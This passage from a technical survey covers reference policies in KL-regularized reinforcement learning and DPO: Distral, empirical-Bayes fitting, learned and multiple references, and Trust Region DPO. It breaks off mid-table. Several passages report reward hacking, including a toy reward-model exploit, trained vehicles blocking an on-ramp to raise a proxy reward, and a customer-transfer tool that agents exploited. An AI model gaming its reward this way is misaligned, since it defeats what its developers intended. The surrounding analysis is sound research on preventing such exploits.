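The second step chooses the π₀ that minimizes the average penalty. For a single decision, the answer is the arithmetic mean of the task policies, π̄ = (1/n) Σ πᵢ. The proof splits log(πᵢ/π₀) into log(πᵢ/π̄) + log(π̄/π₀). The second part is the same function for every task, so averaging over tasks gives

(1/n) Σ KL(πᵢ‖π₀) = (1/n) Σ KL(πᵢ‖π̄) + KL(π̄‖π₀).

Only the last term depends on π₀, and it is zero when π₀ = π̄. The remaining penalty is the mutual information between task and action, which measures how much an action reveals, on average, about the agent's task. With the best shared reference, the penalty therefore applies only to task-specific behavior.

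Suppose an agent can go forward, left or right. In task 1 it goes forward with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and in task 2 it goes forward with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The mean policy has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Only a turn shows which task the agent is doing, and it provides log 2 nats of information. The average penalty is therefore 0.2 × log 2, or 0.14 nats. With a uniform reference, it would be 0.60 nats.

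The weights in the average change over a sequence of decisions. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best reference averages the task policies, weighting each by the probability of its task given everything that has happened so far. After a left turn in the example, the reference would follow the policy for task 1. A reference that averaged several language models in this way would give the most weight to the model most likely to have written the opening words.

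### Fitting the reference as empirical Bayes

Teh and colleagues remark that their alternating scheme resembles expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Without the entropy term, the correspondence is exact. The derivation of π* showed that, for a fixed π₀, the largest value of task i's objective is β log Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the average of exp(rᵢ/β) under π₀. Summing over tasks gives

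Σᵢ (E[rᵢ] − β KL(πᵢ‖π₀)) ≤ β Σᵢ log E_π₀[exp(rᵢ/β)].

The right side has the form of a log marginal likelihood, with exp(rᵢ/β) in place of the likelihood. Each task corresponds to one of the 18 batters, and the action corresponds to that batter's unknown ability. Fitting π₀ then corresponds to fitting the prior over the batters' abilities.

The first EM step makes the two sides equal by setting each πᵢ to its optimum. The second raises the left side by setting π₀ to the mean of those optima. Together they give the update

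π₀(y) ← (1/n) Σᵢ π₀(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ.

Statisticians know this update well. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation and Testing for Sparse and Heteroscedastic Signals* (2021) derives the update, which sets the prior to the average of the posteriors, and *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) traces its practical use to a 1978 paper by Nan Laird.

The prior for the batters had only a mean and a variance to estimate, but a prior that can take any shape tends to overfit. Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues (2016) explain in *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* that the marginal likelihood of M observations is highest for a prior that puts all its probability on at most M points.

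The same happens to a reference policy. In one example, going left earns 2 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, going right earns 0 and 2, and going forward earns 1.5 in both. The reference starts with equal probabilities, and we repeat the update. At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of going forward by 1.07, until the reference and both task policies always go forward. At β = 0.5, each round multiplies those odds by 0.72, and the reference ends up divided equally between left and right. The outcome switches at about β = 0.82. With two tasks, the final reference never keeps all three actions.

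The usual remedy, which Klebanov and colleagues describe, is to subtract a penalty for priors that are too rough. Distral's entropy term has a similar effect. In the grid experiment, Teh and colleagues also added one imaginary observation of every action in every state, so that the shared policy gave every action a nonzero probability.

McAlinn and Takanashi point out that Zᵢ is evidence only if exp(rᵢ/β) is a likelihood, and a smoother prior does not solve this problem. Suppose that going forward exploits a flaw in the reward model and has a gold reward of −1 in both tasks, while the other rewards are correct. At β = 1, a fixed reference with equal probabilities gives an average gold reward of 0.80, but the estimated reference gives −1 because both policies always use the exploit. At β = 0.5, the estimated reference happens to drop the exploit and gives 1.96, compared with 1.18 for the fixed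 reference.

Averaging over the batters worked because each player's luck was independent of the others'. When one reward model scores every task, its errors can be the same across tasks. The shared reference keeps whatever the task policies have in common, so if they all exploit the same error, the reference will too.

### One task and an unrestricted reference

With only one task, the average contains a single policy, so the update sets the reference to the current policy. This resets the penalty to zero, and the next round can move just as far again. Running k rounds at strength β is equivalent to running one round at strength β/k, so the effective penalty for moving away from the original reference weakens with every round.

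In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first round at β = 2 raises the expected gold reward, but after four rounds the policy is far worse than the original reference. As the rounds continue, all the probability goes to C, the response with the highest proxy reward. No shrinkage toward the original reference remains, even though every round applied the full penalty. The same arithmetic applies when developers reset the reference during training, so the number of resets matters as much as β.

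Teh and colleagues describe this collapse and compare it to trust-region methods, which limit the size of each step but not the total distance. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves the statistical counterpart for a neural network fitted to one dataset. If the prior over the network's parameters can take any shape, the prior with the highest marginal likelihood is identical to its own posterior, and both put all their probability on parameters that maximize the likelihood.

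In *Rational Expectations in Empirical Bayes*, Dardanoni and Demichelis (2024) argue that the prior and posterior should coincide because beliefs already updated by the data need no further adjustment. This is reasonable when the prior summarizes many cases. With only one case, a prior meets the requirement by agreeing completely with that single observation, which is an extreme form of using the same data twice.

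Whether the collapse is harmful depends on the reward. *VariBASed* (2026), a method for planning under uncertainty, repeatedly distills the improved policy into a new prior because the sequence converges to the optimal policy. This convergence is the aim if the reward is correct, but it leads to complete over-optimization if the reward is a flawed proxy.

Distral's entropy term prevents the collapse. With one task, the policy settles at a distribution proportional to exp(r/c), which is the optimum for a fixed reference that gives every action equal probability. The policy is therefore still shrunk toward a fixed target, and β affects only how fast it gets there. A language model that gave every token equal probability would produce gibberish, so a second penalty, toward a fixed SFT model, would be a better way to prevent the collapse. The policy would then settle at a distribution proportional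 to π_SFT exp(r/c).

### Withholding information from the reference

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, found another way to keep a learned reference from copying the policy, which was to withhold part of the policy's input from the reference. In their experiments with simulated walking bodies, the policy received the position of the goal, while the reference might receive only the body's own joint angles and similar measurements. The best reference is then the average of the policy's behavior over all the situations that look the same without the missing information. The goals serve the same role as Distral's tasks, but nobody has to list them.

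Learning a reference that couldn't see the goal sped up training considerably when complex bodies earned rewards only for reaching a goal. It made little or no difference with simple bodies or frequent rewards. In one test, Galashov and colleagues instead used an old copy of the policy as the reference, replacing it every 100 steps. This worked better than training without a learned reference, but not as well as withholding the goal from the reference.

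Even a reference with no input can help. Across thirty 3D tasks with 648 possible actions, such a reference learned to move forward about 70 percent of the time and backward about 10 percent, and it outperformed a uniform reference. The advantage disappeared when Galashov and colleagues returned to a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, because the designers had already built in much of the same knowledge.

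The best information to withhold from the reference depends on the task. Tirumala and colleagues trained a four-legged body to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Many agents learned only to walk. The agents that learned fastest had a reference that received the body measurements and the position of the box, but not the targets.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models by training one network as both teacher and student. The network receives hints taken from a stronger model's successful actions when it acts as the teacher, but only the task when it acts as the student. The teacher's objective includes a penalty for diverging from the student, and the student learns from the teacher's responses. The student is therefore a learned reference and also the model that developers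 deploy.

On travel planning and simulated customer service, this method outperformed supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, even when the supervised stage included the stronger model's full reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A tool for transferring customers to human staff consistently led to reward hacking, so they removed it from the environment instead of relying on the reference to prevent the exploit.

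A moving reference can also draw on information from outside the policy. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) fits the reference to a planner that simulates many sequences of actions and favors those with high predicted returns. The policy maximizes a learned estimate of future reward, which is unreliable for actions that the planner rarely tries. The KL penalty keeps the policy near actions on which that estimate has been trained. The combined scores on a set of difficult humanoid tasks were as follows:

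| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier method without the penalty | 255 |
| Learned reference, penalty strength 0.1 | 532 |
| Learned reference, penalty strength 1 | 723 |
| Learned reference, penalty strength 9 | 744 |
| Earlier method that only imitates the planner | 590 |

The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 417 to 917 at a penalty strength of 1. On an easier set of tasks, all three strengths scored about the same as pure imitation. Still, the results are some evidence that a learned reference can reduce the harm from an inaccurate learned objective, as long as the reference's information doesn't come from the policy it restrains.

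### Whether prompts count as parallel problems

The penalty compares π(y|x) with π_ref(y|x) for the same prompt x. If the reference can adapt to each prompt separately, then each prompt is a separate problem with only one task, and the update collapses on all of them, even when developers train the language model on thousands of prompts.

Withholding the prompt from the reference would be worse. The best reference would then be the average distribution of responses over all prompts. The remaining penalty would be the mutual information between prompt and response, so the policy would be penalized for tailoring its responses to the prompt. This kind of penalty makes more sense in control problems, because the same few actions are useful in many states. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) reports that learning the average distribution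 of actions can improve on an algorithm with an implicit uniform reference.

Han and colleagues could pool prompts in EBPO because success rates are numbers on a common scale. Responses to a coding question and a medical question have no such scale. But a reference policy shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns from some prompts carries over to others. Developers could use this by fitting the reference on one set of prompts and training the policy on another. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) similarly averages the parameter estimates from earlier tasks to obtain the prior mean for the next. Separating the prompts would protect against errors specific to one prompt, but not against a reward model that overrates long answers on every prompt.

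Some developers now train specialist models for different domains and combine them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling such specialists into one student. The student can then be trained further in each specialty to produce stronger teachers. This resembles Distral's loop, but a mathematics prompt normally has only one relevant teacher, so there is little to average. The student also learns from its own samples, which minimizes KL(student‖teacher) instead of Distral's KL(πᵢ‖π₀), and the results depend on its initial policy. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that such a student can fail to recover some of its teachers' abilities.

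Different users answering the same prompt fit the statistical model better. Their preferred policies are distributions over the same set of responses, so averaging them is meaningful, and the reference should not depend on the user's identity. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies a population of users with a separate policy for each, but it keeps one fixed reference for everyone, such as the SFT model. Estimating the reference from all the users would let each user's policy draw on the others' preferences, which would help most for users who have given only a few.

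## Other models as the reference, one or several

A developer with only one task can still pull the policy toward a model other than the one it started from, because any language model that assigns probabilities to responses can serve as the reference. DPO makes this easy because it needs only the reference's log-probabilities for the stored responses, which the developer can compute once before training.

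### Replacing the starting model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual reference and varied the penalty strength. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, on about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 prompts with GPT-4's own and the score corrects for length. The last column gives the share of validation pairs in which the trained Mistral policy gave the preferred response the higher probability.

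| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Pairs Mistral ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | unusable text | 70.4% |

Well-known recipes of the time used β = 0.1, which was too strong for both models. As β decreased, the scores rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in over-optimization. But GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the test was not independent of what training optimized.

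The formula for π* explains how a weak reference can cap performance. Let a policy's margin on a pair be m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the preferred response is more probable. At the optimum,

m* = m_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β,

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose m_ref is −60, which is possible for responses of a few hundred tokens. At β = 0.1, the rewards must differ by 6 before the two responses become equally probable, so 99.75 percent of people would have to prefer y_w. At β = 0.01 a difference of 0.6 is enough, or agreement among 65 percent.

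The same limit appears during training. Training raises the policy's margin on each pair with a weight of σ(β(m_ref − m)), which is why *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference a "data weight adjuster". If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In the example with β = 0.1, the weight has dropped to 0.0025 by the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, so training on that pair has almost stopped.

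### Stronger references

A reference with better margins would relax this limit, so Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references, choosing the best β for each combination.

| Reference | Its own score | Trained Mistral | Trained Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6 or 8.5 | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 15.4 | 11.2 |

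They concluded that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Four combinations are weak evidence for such a rule, and the gain for Tulu 2 is only 0.7 points. That is less than the standard error of a score near 11 percent on 804 prompts, which is about 1.1 points if each prompt counts as a simple win or loss.

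The 4-point gain for Mistral is more convincing, but it may come mostly from imitating the reference. At β = 10, the weight σ(β(m_ref − m)) is close to 1 when the policy's margin is half a nat below the reference's and close to 0 when it is half a nat above. Training then does little more than raise the policy's margins to those of the reference. Mistral still scored 18.7 at this setting. Even its best score was slightly below that of the reference, which has the same number of parameters, so a developer could have used the reference instead.

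Liu and colleagues also tested a reference that ignores the prompt, using the starting model's probability for the response alone. Mistral scored 13.6 when trained with this reference, compared with 16.3 with the ordinary one. One would expect this drop if such a reference penalizes the policy for tailoring its responses to the prompt.

A developer without a stronger model to use as the reference can train one. Pan and colleagues train the starting model on the preference pairs, then use the result as the reference for a second DPO run from the same starting model on the same pairs. Across models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the second run scored an average of 2.5 points higher than ordinary training on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

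This method uses the same data twice. If both runs used DPO and reached their exact optima, the result would match a single run with a weaker penalty, because the values of 1/β add. Pan and colleagues also searched for the best β in the ordinary runs, so a weaker penalty alone should not explain the gain. They attribute the gain to how training weights the pairs. Pairs that the first run learned to rank correctly get more weight from the start, and pairs it failed to learn get less. This helps if the pairs with less weight are mislabeled, but hurts if they are just hard to learn.

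Liu and colleagues tried a similar two-stage run on Mistral, with β = 0.01 followed by β = 1. The exact optimum would be the same as for a single run at β = 0.0099, which is almost the same β as in the first stage. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

None of these experiments has a gold reward independent of the labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does, because it uses simulated control tasks with a known true reward. In one task, the proxy reward was the average speed of traffic, and the trained vehicles blocked an on-ramp to keep other cars off the highway. The researchers tried several penalties for departing from reference policies that imitated a few human demonstrations or earlier strategies, but these references performed too poorly for any of the penalties to work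 well.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the same weak references to correct the proxy reward, through preferences between the references' behavior and that of the policy trained on the proxy. They simulated these preferences from the true reward. The resulting policies outperformed the reference in all four tasks. A poor reference can therefore help expose errors in a reward even when it is a bad target for the policy.

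### Combining several references

With several candidate references π₁, …, π_K, a developer can penalize departure from all of them at once. Let the weights α_k be positive and add up to one. The combined penalty is

Σ α_k KL(π‖π_k) = E_π[log π(y|x) − Σ α_k log π_k(y|x)].

The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the π_k(y|x)^α_k. Dividing this product by its sum over all responses, F(x), gives the geometric mixture G, and the penalty becomes

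Σ α_k KL(π‖π_k) = KL(π‖G) − log F(x).

The last term does not depend on π, so the penalties together are equivalent to one penalty toward G. The optimal policy is proportional to G exp(r/β). Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved this result in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*.

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, had earlier considered an exact solution too difficult and used a bound instead. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

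Σ α_k log(π/π_k) ≤ log(Σ α_k π/π_k) = log(π/h), where h = 1/(Σ α_k/π_k).

Replacing the true penalty with this larger one gives a lower bound on the objective. The policy that maximizes the bound is proportional to h exp(r/β), where the effective reference h is a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities. The resulting method, Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO), uses h in place of π_ref in the DPO loss.

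An arithmetic mixture appears when the KL divergences run in the other direction. These forward divergences average over responses from the references instead of the policy, and

Σ α_k KL(π_k‖π) = KL(Σ α_k π_k‖π) + a constant.

The same identity made the average of the task policies the best shared reference in Distral.

An example shows how much the choice matters. If a response has probability 0.1 under one model and 0.000001 under another, the mixtures give it roughly the following probabilities.

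| Mixture | Equal weights | Weight of 0.9 on the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Geometric | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic | 0.000002 | 0.00001 |

If the models agree on the relative probabilities of all other responses, rescaling the geometric and harmonic values to sum to one would change them by at most about 10 percent. With equal weights, the response needs about 5β more reward under the geometric mixture than under the arithmetic one to reach the same odds. Under the harmonic mixture, it needs about 10β more than under the arithmetic one.

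If any model gives a response zero probability, the geometric mixture does too, because it is a product, while the arithmetic mixture keeps every response that at least one model can produce. If a model gives a response a low but nonzero probability, a developer can reduce the effect on the geometric mixture by giving that model less weight, but this hardly changes the harmonic mixture.

Whether a veto helps depends on which responses it removes. In the earlier three-response example, response C exploits the reward model, and the two references give it probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. With β = 0.5 and equal weights, the expected gold reward is −0.44 with the arithmetic mixture, −0.09 with the geometric and 0.20 with the harmonic. The safer reference alone gives 0.42. If C were instead an excellent response that one model rarely produces, the order would reverse, because the veto would worsen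 coverage.

Statisticians who shrink toward several targets use an arithmetic mixture of priors, and the data then shift weight toward the prior that predicted them best. The data don't shift the weights in a geometric mixture. For example, if two normal priors have the same variance and means of −2 and 2, their equally weighted geometric mixture is a single normal prior centered at 0, although neither prior peaks there, while the arithmetic mixture keeps both peaks.

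A developer can use an arithmetic mixture with the ordinary reverse penalty, which is safer than using the forward penalty that gives rise to it. Under the forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y|x) = β A(y|x)/(c(x) − r(x, y)),

where A is the arithmetic mixture and the constant c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, reducing the reference probability of C from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers its final probability from 0.59 to 0.12 under the reverse penalty. Under the forward penalty it stays at 0.81. The forward penalty measures how well the policy covers the reference's usual responses, so it hardly restrains a policy that adds a response the reference almost never gives.

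Aminian and colleagues also bound how far the penalized objective falls short when the reward is estimated from n comparisons. With the geometric mixture and a fixed β, this shortfall decreases at least as fast as 1/n. But the bound includes a factor of exp(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5, this factor is almost 500 million, so the bound gives a rate of improvement but no useful guarantee for realistic datasets.

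### MRPO with two or three references

Unrelated language models can assign very different probabilities to the same text. Le and colleagues report log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, enough to make training unstable. They therefore clip each additional reference's log-probability to within a few percent of the starting model's. If the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −200, a 5 percent limit keeps the others between −210 and −190.

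On one small dataset, a Llama 2 chat model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 54 percent of test pairs correctly. Adding a Mistral model as a second reference reduced accuracy to 45 percent without clipping, but raised it to 61 percent with the best clipping limit. With a second reference from the Llama family, training was stable without clipping, but accuracy reached only 56 percent at best. Le and colleagues conclude that a second reference works better when it differs from the first, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the reference should resemble the policy. Clipping may reconcile the two findings, because it keeps even an unrelated reference fairly close to the starting model.

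On three larger datasets, MRPO improved the Llama model's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but improved Mistral's by only about 1 point or less when Llama was the added reference model. These accuracies are hard to interpret because Le and colleagues score a response by β log(π/π_ref), with h as the reference for MRPO, so changing the reference changes the score even if the policy stays the same.

Tests of the models' own answers avoid this problem. With three references, MRPO's average score over six standard benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO's for each of three starting models. Most of the gain came from a single benchmark each time. For Mistral, the score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 53.7 to 60.5, while the other five changes almost cancelled out. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the average rose by only 0.2 points.

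### Seven references for one small policy

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) tested whether more references and better weights would help. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The seven references were that same model, two larger Qwen models, and one model each from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

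They compared four new ways to set the weights:

- Validation accuracy: each reference's weight is proportional to the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability per token.
- Validation confidence: the weight is proportional to the average absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities per token, whether or not the ranking is correct.
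- Recent confidence: the same calculation on the previous batch of training pairs. A variant puts all the weight on the most confident reference.
- Thompson sampling: each batch uses one reference. The method chooses a reference more often if validation accuracy tended to rise after its earlier batches.

The experiments used both MRPO's harmonic reference and a simpler loss, the weighted sum of separate DPO losses. Thompson sampling and the all-or-nothing variant reduce to ordinary DPO with a changing reference. The baselines were DPO with each single reference and MRPO's original rule, which sets the weights separately for each training pair.

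The training runs used 5,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with five random seeds, and 5,000 pairs from the general dataset UltraFeedback, with three. On SafeRLHF, all the new rules had higher average accuracy than the original one, but DPO with a single reference did better than every mixture for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, the same six references outperformed every mixture except validation accuracy weighting combined with the sum of DPO losses. That mixture had a slightly higher average than any single reference, although the error bars were wide.

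Training on UltraFeedback also failed numerically in some cases. The original rule produced invalid gradients within five batches with either loss, so the new rules' only advantage over it there is that they finished training. Recent confidence weighting failed too. (Wu and Echarghaoui at one point list validation accuracy weighting among the failures instead, but they report a score for it.) Lowering the learning rate and limiting gradient size did not help.

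Wu and Echarghaoui attribute part of the instability to the harmonic reference. Its logarithm is close to the minimum of several similar numbers, so they argue that small errors could change the result. But this kind of soft minimum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, and the sum of DPO losses, which contains no soft minimum, also failed. A problem with numerical precision or the code therefore seems at least as likely.

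They also suggest that several references pull the gradient in contradictory directions, but this cannot happen for a single pair. In the gradients derived by Le and colleagues, every reference pushes the policy's margin in the same direction, and only the size differs.

The exact geometric mixture was not among the methods, though it would have been the simplest to compute. F(x) cancels in the DPO loss, so the mixture's margin is the weighted average of the references' margins.

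### Why the choice of reference hardly mattered

Wu and Echarghaoui infer that the choice among single references has little effect, and that a reference serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence. A simpler explanation is that they divided each response's log-ratio by its length but kept β at 0.1, which leaves the reference little influence on the training weights. Suppose that one reference favors the preferred response by 0.5 nats per token, another favors the rejected one by the same amount, and the policy initially favors neither. The two references give the pair training weights of 0.51 and 0.49. In ordinary DPO with responses of 200 tokens, the reference margins would be 100 and −100 nats, and the weights would be nearly 1 and nearly 0.

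With a penalty this weak, only a reference with extreme margins can have much influence. Phi-3 had such margins. It was the most confident of the seven, was often wrong, and did worse than the others as a single reference. Both confidence rules gave it most of the weight, which Wu and Echarghaoui identify as the likely reason the rules did poorly.

They scored each policy by the share of 1,000 test pairs in which it gave the preferred response the higher probability per token. They did not evaluate any text the policies wrote, so they measured neither grammatical coherence nor over-optimization, which concerns the responses a policy produces. Ranking accuracy and benchmark scores can move in opposite directions, as when Liu and colleagues lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005 for Mistral and accuracy rose from 60.5 to 70.4 percent while the benchmark score fell from 16.3 to 12.4.

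Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge that they used a small policy, few seeds, one pass over the data and no full search over β or the learning rate. The references also performed similarly on both datasets, which left little room for a weighting rule to improve the results.

They support their conclusion with an analogy to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero even though nobody expects the true coefficients to be zero. The data determine most of the answer, they argue, and statisticians rarely shrink toward several promising solutions at once. But for coefficients b and targets b_k with strengths λ_k,

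Σ λ_k ‖b − b_k‖² = Λ ‖b − b̄‖² + a constant,

where Λ is the sum of the strengths and b̄ is the weighted average of the targets. Several ridge targets are therefore equivalent to one target with the combined strength. This is the geometric mixture again, written for normal priors, and it leaves open where the single target should be.

The batting averages show that the target's position can matter a great deal. With only 45 at-bats per player, shrinking toward a fixed target of 0.250 removed about two thirds of the error, while shrinking toward 0.800 removed almost none. In ridge regression, an arbitrary target does little harm when the data are plentiful, and users normally choose the shrinkage strength by cross-validation, which Wu and Echarghaoui did not do for β.

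The analogy also omits the starting point. Ridge regression has the same solution wherever the calculation begins, but a language model trained for 100 or 200 small steps from Qwen2.5-0.5B still depends partly on that model, whichever reference appears in the loss.

### Weights from the training pair, from accuracy and from evidence

MRPO's original rule makes α_k proportional to |m_k|, the size of reference k's margin on the current training pair. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this uses the label twice, first to choose the weights and then to compute the loss, and so makes the training loss too low. Using the label twice would be a fault because the DPO loss falls when the reference's margin falls, so weights chosen to minimize the loss would favor the reference that ranks the pair most wrongly.

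The original rule, however, does not use the label. It takes an absolute value, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves the weights unchanged. Its defect is instead that the weights for a response depend on the response it is paired with. If y₁ is paired with y₂ in one case and y₃ in another, the loss uses two different reference probabilities for y₁. No single policy then serves as the reference, so the derivation of π* no longer applies.

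Fixed weights from held-out pairs avoid both problems, but they are very different from the weights statisticians would calculate from the marginal likelihood. Suppose that two references rank 60 and 55 percent of 1,000 validation pairs correctly. Weights proportional to accuracy would be 0.52 and 0.48. If we instead treat each reference as a forecaster that is right with a fixed probability equal to its accuracy, the evidence favors the first by about 3.7 million to one.

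Confidence weighting departs further from the marginal likelihood, because it rewards a large margin even when the ranking is wrong. If we treat a reference's margin m as a forecast that people will choose the preferred response with probability σ(m), a margin of −5 lowers its log-likelihood by about 5 nats, compared with 0.7 for a margin of zero. The marginal likelihood would therefore have penalized Phi-3 heavily for its confident mistakes.

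A developer could also weight the references by the probabilities they give to held-out good responses. Unrelated models can differ by hundreds of nats on one response, so this marginal-likelihood weighting would usually settle on one reference quickly. Wu and Echarghaoui recommend something close to choosing a single reference, for other reasons.

That reference may not produce the best policy, though. In their experiments, the correlation between a reference's accuracy and the accuracy of the policy trained with it was only 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 (standard error 0.31) on UltraFeedback. Thompson sampling was meant to measure a reference's effect on the policy directly, but validation accuracy did not change after 30 to 40 percent of the batches, so the method had little to learn from.

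## Updating the reference while training on stored preferences

A developer who wants a better reference than the starting model can use the policy itself instead of a second model, because the policy should improve during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly move the reference toward the current policy while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They call the method Trust Region DPO, after optimization methods that limit the size of each step. They report less over-optimization than with a fixed reference, even though each update weakens the pull toward the SFT model.

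### How DPO can lower both probabilities

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through its margin on each pair, m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a probability of 0.2. If training changes these to 0.3 and 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.1. If it changes them to 0.15 and 0.01, the margin rises to 2.7, so the loss is lower even though the preferred response has become less likely. The 0.24 of probability that the pair lost has gone to other responses.

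Gorbatovski and colleagues draw on an earlier argument for why this happens. As the policy moves away from the reference, KL(π_ref‖π) rises above zero. This divergence is the average of log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x) over responses from the reference, so those responses lose log-probability on average. Developers often train the SFT model on the preferred responses, so these would tend to become less likely too. The argument is not conclusive, because the preferred responses in the data can become more likely even when the average log-probability falls. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could succeed by raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, but they cite evidence that both usually become less likely.

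### Why a new reference might help

Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss. Let s = β(m_ref − m), which is zero when the policy equals the reference and becomes negative as training raises the margin. The slope of the loss is proportional to the training weight σ(s), and its curvature is

σ(s)∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) ∇s ∇sᵀ.

At s = 0, the two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25. At s = −4, both are about 0.018, so the loss is almost flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that if training begins by lowering both probabilities, the flat loss makes the drop hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference returns s to zero and restores the curvature.

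This does not explain why the preferred response's probability would recover. The slope pushes the margin up both before and after the copy, and the margin can still grow because the rejected response's probability falls faster than the preferred one's.

The argument is even weaker for identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the reward in the objective with the probability that people prefer the response. Its loss is (m − m_ref − 1/(2β))², which is smallest when the margin has increased by 1/(2β), or 50 nats at β = 0.01. A squared loss has the same curvature at every margin. Yet in the tests on Llama 3, updating the reference improved IPO more than DPO.

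*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues) studies pairs on which the reference prefers the rejected response. On these pairs, DPO's training signal weakens while the policy still ranks the responses wrongly. Updating the reference might also help here, because copying the policy into the reference would reset the training weight to 0.5.

### Soft and hard updates

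The hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every τ training steps. The soft update merges a fraction α of them after every step:

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.

With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the reference is a moving average of the policy's parameters, a technique developers also use in reinforcement learning.

When models are close together, averaging their parameters is roughly the same as taking a geometric mixture of their policies. If training reached its optimum before every merge, each merge would move the reference by αr/β on the log scale. After k merges and one more round of training, the policy would match the result of a single run with penalty strength β/(1 + kα). A hard update is the case α = 1. With a smaller α, the original penalty still weakens, but more slowly.

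Gorbatovski and colleagues first tried both updates on the small simulation used by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. A tiny recurrent network produces one of nine sequences of actions. It learns to imitate three of them, then trains for 200 passes on a single preference between two of those three. Averaged over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO with a fixed reference moved probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With a soft update at α = 0.6 or a hard update every eight steps, the preferred sequence gained probability on average and those seven lost it.

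Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) scores each response separately against a common baseline and lets developers weight losses and gains separately. With that baseline held fixed, lowering the probability of the preferred response always raises the KTO loss. In the simulation, KTO raised the probability of the preferred sequence even with a fixed reference.

The simulation shows that updating the reference can change where the probability goes, but not that curvature is the reason. It also contains only one preference, which is correct by construction, so repeated updates have no wrong label to amplify.

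### Dialogue and summarization

The larger experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained for one pass on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness or on summaries of Reddit posts. For 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for Trust Region DPO with α = 0.6 or τ = 512, leaving out ties.

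| Model | Update | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | soft | 42.4 to 32.4 | 46.4 to 41.8 |
| 2.8 billion | hard | 39.8 to 36.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9 billion | soft | 35.0 to 40.6 | 40.0 to 47.8 |
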